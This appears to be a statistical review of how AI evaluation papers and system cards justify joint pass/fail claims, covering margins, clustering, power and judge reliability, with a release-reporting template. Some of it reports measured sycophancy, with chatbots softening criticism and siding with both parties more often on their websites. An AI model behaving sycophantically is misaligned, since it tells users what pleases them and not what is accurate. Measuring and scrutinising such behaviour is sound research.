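Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four chatbots' consumer websites with their developer programming interfaces (APIs). They measured four kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism and siding with both parties to a conflict. Their rule corrected for multiple testing because they wanted to make separate claims about each model and measure.

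Sycophancy was significantly higher on the website in 11 of the 16 comparisons, significantly lower in two, and not significantly different in three. A claim that every chatbot is more sycophantic on its website on all four measures would be false. For example, DeepSeek sided with both parties in 43% of conflicts on its website and 82.3% through its API. Claude was the only model with significantly more sycophancy on its website on all four measures, so the joint claim follows for Claude. Picking out Claude after seeing the results requires a correction across the four models, but its corrected p-values were all below 0.001.

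The other two papers use explicit joint rules. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026), image generators learn mainly from scores they give their own images, while outside models score a small share. Chen and Pan compare this method with having a separate model score every image. They declare a method non-inferior only if it passes on both GenEval and DPG-Bench, two tests of how well images match their prompts.

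In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ask whether a language model's internal activations help predict which of its answers are wrong. Their baseline detector combines five other sources of information, such as the answer's text and the model's token probabilities. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. The baseline's AUROC must be less than 0.02 below that of each detector that uses only one of the five sources. In a separate joint test, the full detector, which adds the activations to the baseline, must beat each of these single-source detectors.

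### Whether the margins are tight enough

Chen and Pan set each margin at half the difference between their comparison method and a version trained without outside scores. For the generator Scale-RAE, the GenEval scores were 56.0 and 44.9, which gives a margin of 5.55 points. But the generator scored 49.5 before training, so training without outside scores had made it worse. Using the score before training as the baseline would have given a margin of 3.25 points.

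| Generator and benchmark | Score before this training | Comparison method | Lowest score within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 49.5 | 56.0 | 50.45 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 76.9 | 79.0 | 76.75 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 73.0 | 76.8 | 73.10 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 85.0 | 85.9 | 84.00 |

A method could make both generators slightly worse on DPG-Bench and still be within the margins. A stricter rule would require the method to preserve at least half of the comparison method's gain over the original generator. The margins would then be 3.25 and 1.05 points for Scale-RAE, and 1.90 and 0.45 points for Show-o2.

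The main claim still holds after this change. When outside models score one image in 32, the full method's lower bounds for Scale-RAE are −1.00 on GenEval and +0.27 on DPG-Bench, and those for Show-o2 are −1.62 and −0.36. All four are within the stricter margins. With one image in 64 scored, the method passes under the published margins but fails all four stricter ones.

Li and colleagues say that their tolerance of 0.02 has not been externally validated. On one task, which asks for the codes of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, activations improved the AUROC by only 0.0016, less than a twelfth of the tolerance. To justify the tolerance, a user of the detector would need to know how many additional errors would go unnoticed.

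One of the stricter checks also depends on the tolerance, because it requires the baseline's loss to be within the tolerance and the gain from activations to exceed it. For the model Qwen on multiple-choice questions, the lower bounds were −0.0112 for the baseline and +0.0189 for the gain. The result passes only with a tolerance between about 0.011 and 0.019, and fails at 0.02.

The direct comparison doesn't need a tolerance. On the same two tasks, the one-sided 95% lower bounds on the full detector's advantage over the best single-source detector were +0.0048 and +0.0145. These bounds allow a false-pass rate of 5%. At 2.5%, they would be roughly +0.004 and +0.013, so the full detector would still pass.

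### What counts as an independent unit

Chen and Pan calculate each lower bound by subtracting 2.776 standard errors from the measured difference. This multiplier comes from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, because their independent units are five training runs. For each run they average the difference over all prompts, then calculate the standard error from the five averages. Using 1.96 with so few runs would raise the false-pass rate from 2.5% to about 6%.

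Every run uses the same prompts, so these bounds account for variation between training runs but not between sets of prompts. The standard error from sampling prompts was 1.35 points on GenEval and 0.58 on DPG-Bench for the original Scale-RAE, and 1.15 and 0.48 for Show-o2. The difference between two methods scored on the same prompts would have about the same standard error if their scores had equal variances and a correlation of 0.5.

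Adding this error would not change the verdict for scoring one image in 32 under the published margins. With both the extra error and the stricter margins, Scale-RAE would still pass but Show-o2 would be unresolved. The paper's claim that scoring one image in 16 significantly outperforms scoring every image is also less secure for Show-o2, whose lower bounds would fall from +0.87 and +0.04 to about −0.1 and −0.4, even with a multiplier of 1.96.

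Training runs are suitable units for a claim about a training method, but a developer releases one model. In the comparison with one image in 32 on Scale-RAE, the GenEval difference had a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. A method can therefore pass on average while a model trained with it fails. The developer should test the model it plans to release, with scenarios as the units.

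Afrasyab has 1,200 pairs of answers, but only 300 question variants, because four models answered each one. The prompt turned 348 answers from unsafe to safe and 52 from safe to unsafe. If all 1,200 pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√[(400 ÷ 1,200 − 0.247²) ÷ 1,200] = 1.5 percentage points.

This reproduces the published interval of 21.8 to 27.7 points almost exactly, so the interval doesn't account for the four models answering the same questions. If the four models' differences were perfectly correlated within each variant, the standard error would double to 3.0 points. The lower bound would still be 18.8 points, so the repeated questions cannot explain the measured safety gain.

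For the code-naming task, Li and colleagues resample 1,508 prompts instead of treating all 8,664 answers as independent. This accounts for dependence between answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts that contain the same code. An answer counts as wrong if it contains a code that doesn't exist, and the code alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.9826. A detector may therefore do well by memorising codes it saw in training.

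The researchers tried to put answers with shared codes or prompts in the same group, but 99.2% of the answers ended up in one group, so they could not estimate performance on entirely new codes. In another analysis, they prevented only the invented codes from appearing in both training and test data. The full detector's lower bound against the code-only detector fell to −0.0332, and the baseline's to −0.0463, well outside the tolerance. This grouping uses the correct labels, which could bias the result in either direction. Still, the evidence supports their joint claim only for new prompts that may produce familiar codes.

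### Planned power and the number of attempts

Klem and Peters calculated that they needed 796 observations per interface for 80% power to detect an increase from 50% to 57%. They assumed independent observations, although they planned to give both interfaces the same prompts and run each website prompt three times. Their analysis accounted for the dependence by putting all the answers to a prompt in one cluster.

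The independence assumption probably did little harm. If the two interfaces' scores on a prompt had a correlation of 0.3, a paired comparison would need about 555 prompts, and the study used 1,000.

Leaving the correction for multiple testing out of the planning calculation matters more. The calculation used a 5% level, but correcting for 12 tests reduces the level of each to 0.42%. With 1,000 independent observations per interface, the power falls to about 61%, although a correlation of 0.3 between the interfaces would raise it to about 81%. Low power doesn't invalidate the significant results, but the three non-significant comparisons don't show that the interfaces behave alike. If a claim required one chatbot to pass on all four measures, and the measures were independent, 80% power on each would give only 41% power for the whole claim.

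Afrasyab reports power close to 100% for the observed safety effect and a smallest detectable effect of 4.2 points. Both figures apply only to safety, so they do not show whether the study could rule out a material loss of correct diagnoses.

The number of attempts also affects how to read a pass. Chen and Pan tested eight versions of their method on each generator, and seven of the eight passed on each. The full method with one image in 32 would pass even after a Bonferroni correction for eight versions, though only narrowly on Show-o2, where the GenEval bound would be −3.6 against a margin of 3.7. Li and colleagues report six main analyses without correcting across them. They chose the primary version before accessing the correct labels, so its result doesn't need a correction.

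### Whether the grader measures the claimed behaviour

The medical study's largest uncertainty comes from the language model used as the judge. When Afrasyab had a second model grade the same answers, the safety gain fell from 24.7 points to 13.1. The two judges disagreed on 1,162 of 3,534 answers, and in all but 15 of these, only the first judge called the answer unsafe. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the second judge on all 46 answers they could assess.

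In a sample of 120 answers balanced across models and prompts, clinicians judged 6.7% unsafe, while the first judge flagged 44%. If half the sample came from each prompt and the true overall unsafe rate was 6.7%, the largest possible reduction would be 13.4 points, from 13.4% to zero. The sample is small enough that the true rate could be nearly 13%, but even then, a 24.7-point reduction would require the new prompt to eliminate almost every unsafe answer.

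The evidence for the direction of the effect is better. Afrasyab tested another prompt that had the same section headings but told the model to commit to an answer. The first judge flagged 79.8% of those answers, compared with 22.9% for the safety prompt on the same questions, so the headings alone don't explain the safety prompt's lower rate. To measure the size of the gain, clinicians would need to label a random sample of answers to both prompts without knowing which prompt produced them.

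Klem and Peters used a language-model judge for three of their four measures. In a sample where two human annotators agreed, the humans labelled 30.1% of answers as accepting the user's one-sided framing, but the judge labelled 51.8% that way. If this overcounting differs between websites and APIs, it could create a false difference between them or hide a real one. The fourth measure, siding with both parties, doesn't have this problem because it uses the chatbot's own verdicts on the two versions of each conflict.

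In their tests, ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 points more often on its website than through its API, so a model could pass an API-only release evaluation and still behave unacceptably in the product.

### Verdicts on the four papers

| Paper | Joint claim | Does it follow? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrasyab | The prompt improves safety without a material loss of correct diagnoses | No, and the paper doesn't claim it | New data for one model that meet a margin fixed in advance, with clinicians confirming the safety gain |
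| Klem and Peters | A chatbot is more sycophantic on its website on all four measures | Yes for Claude, no for the other three | Human labels showing that the judge's errors created one of Claude's differences |
| Chen and Pan | Outside scores for one image in 32 are enough for non-inferiority on both benchmarks | Yes, under the published margins | Stricter margins and an allowance for new prompts, which would leave Show-o2 unresolved |
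| Li and colleagues | The full detector beats every single-source detector | Yes, for new prompts with possibly familiar codes | Keeping invented codes out of both training and test data, which reverses the result on the code-naming task |

### Reading a system card

The same checks apply to system cards. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Opus 4, the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests rose by 1.49 percentage points, but the lower bound on this gain depends on the number and grouping of requests. With 1,000 independent requests, none of which both models failed, the bound would be about +0.3 points. If the requests came in groups of ten with an ICC of 0.10, it would be −0.2. Readers need the card's sample size, grouping and interval as well as the two rates. Even a clear gain on this test would support only the safety half of a joint claim.

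OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra resembles a joint rule, but we can't tell from a single blocked release what the numerical limit is or how the company allows for sampling error. We would need a systematic review of system cards, rather than these isolated cases, to tell whether the major laboratories use joint rules with stated margins, cluster-adjusted intervals and planned joint power.

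### A table for reporting a release decision

A release team can fill in the rows up to planned joint power before running the candidate, and the rest afterwards. The last column uses the constructed example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Criteria that must all pass, level of each test, date fixed | Safety and capability, each at 2.5%, fixed before the run |
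| System tested | Model versions, interface, tools and time limits | Both models in the customer product with the same tools |
| Population and weights | Tasks the prompts represent and how they are averaged | Customer tasks, equal weight per scenario |
| Missing outputs | Treatment of timeouts, crashes and lost records | Timeouts and crashes count as incomplete tasks |
| Limits | Required gain or permitted loss, with reasons | Safety above 0; capability above −3 points, to keep half of an earlier gain |
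| Clusters | Definition, number and sizes | 143 scenarios of 10 prompts |
| Planned ICCs | Value for each paired difference and its source | Safety 0.10, capability 0.05, from earlier releases |
| Planned joint power | Assumed true effects and probability of passing everything | 80% for a 5-point safety gain and no capability change |
| Safety result | Difference, clustered standard error, lower bound | +4.6, 1.40, +1.8 points |
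| Capability result | Difference, clustered standard error, lower bound | −1.2, 1.01, −3.2 points |
| Grader check | Human-labelled sample and estimated error for each model | Not yet done |
| Attempts | Candidates tested, earlier evaluations and interim looks | One candidate, one analysis |
| Verdict | Passed, shown to fail or unresolved | Unresolved on capability |
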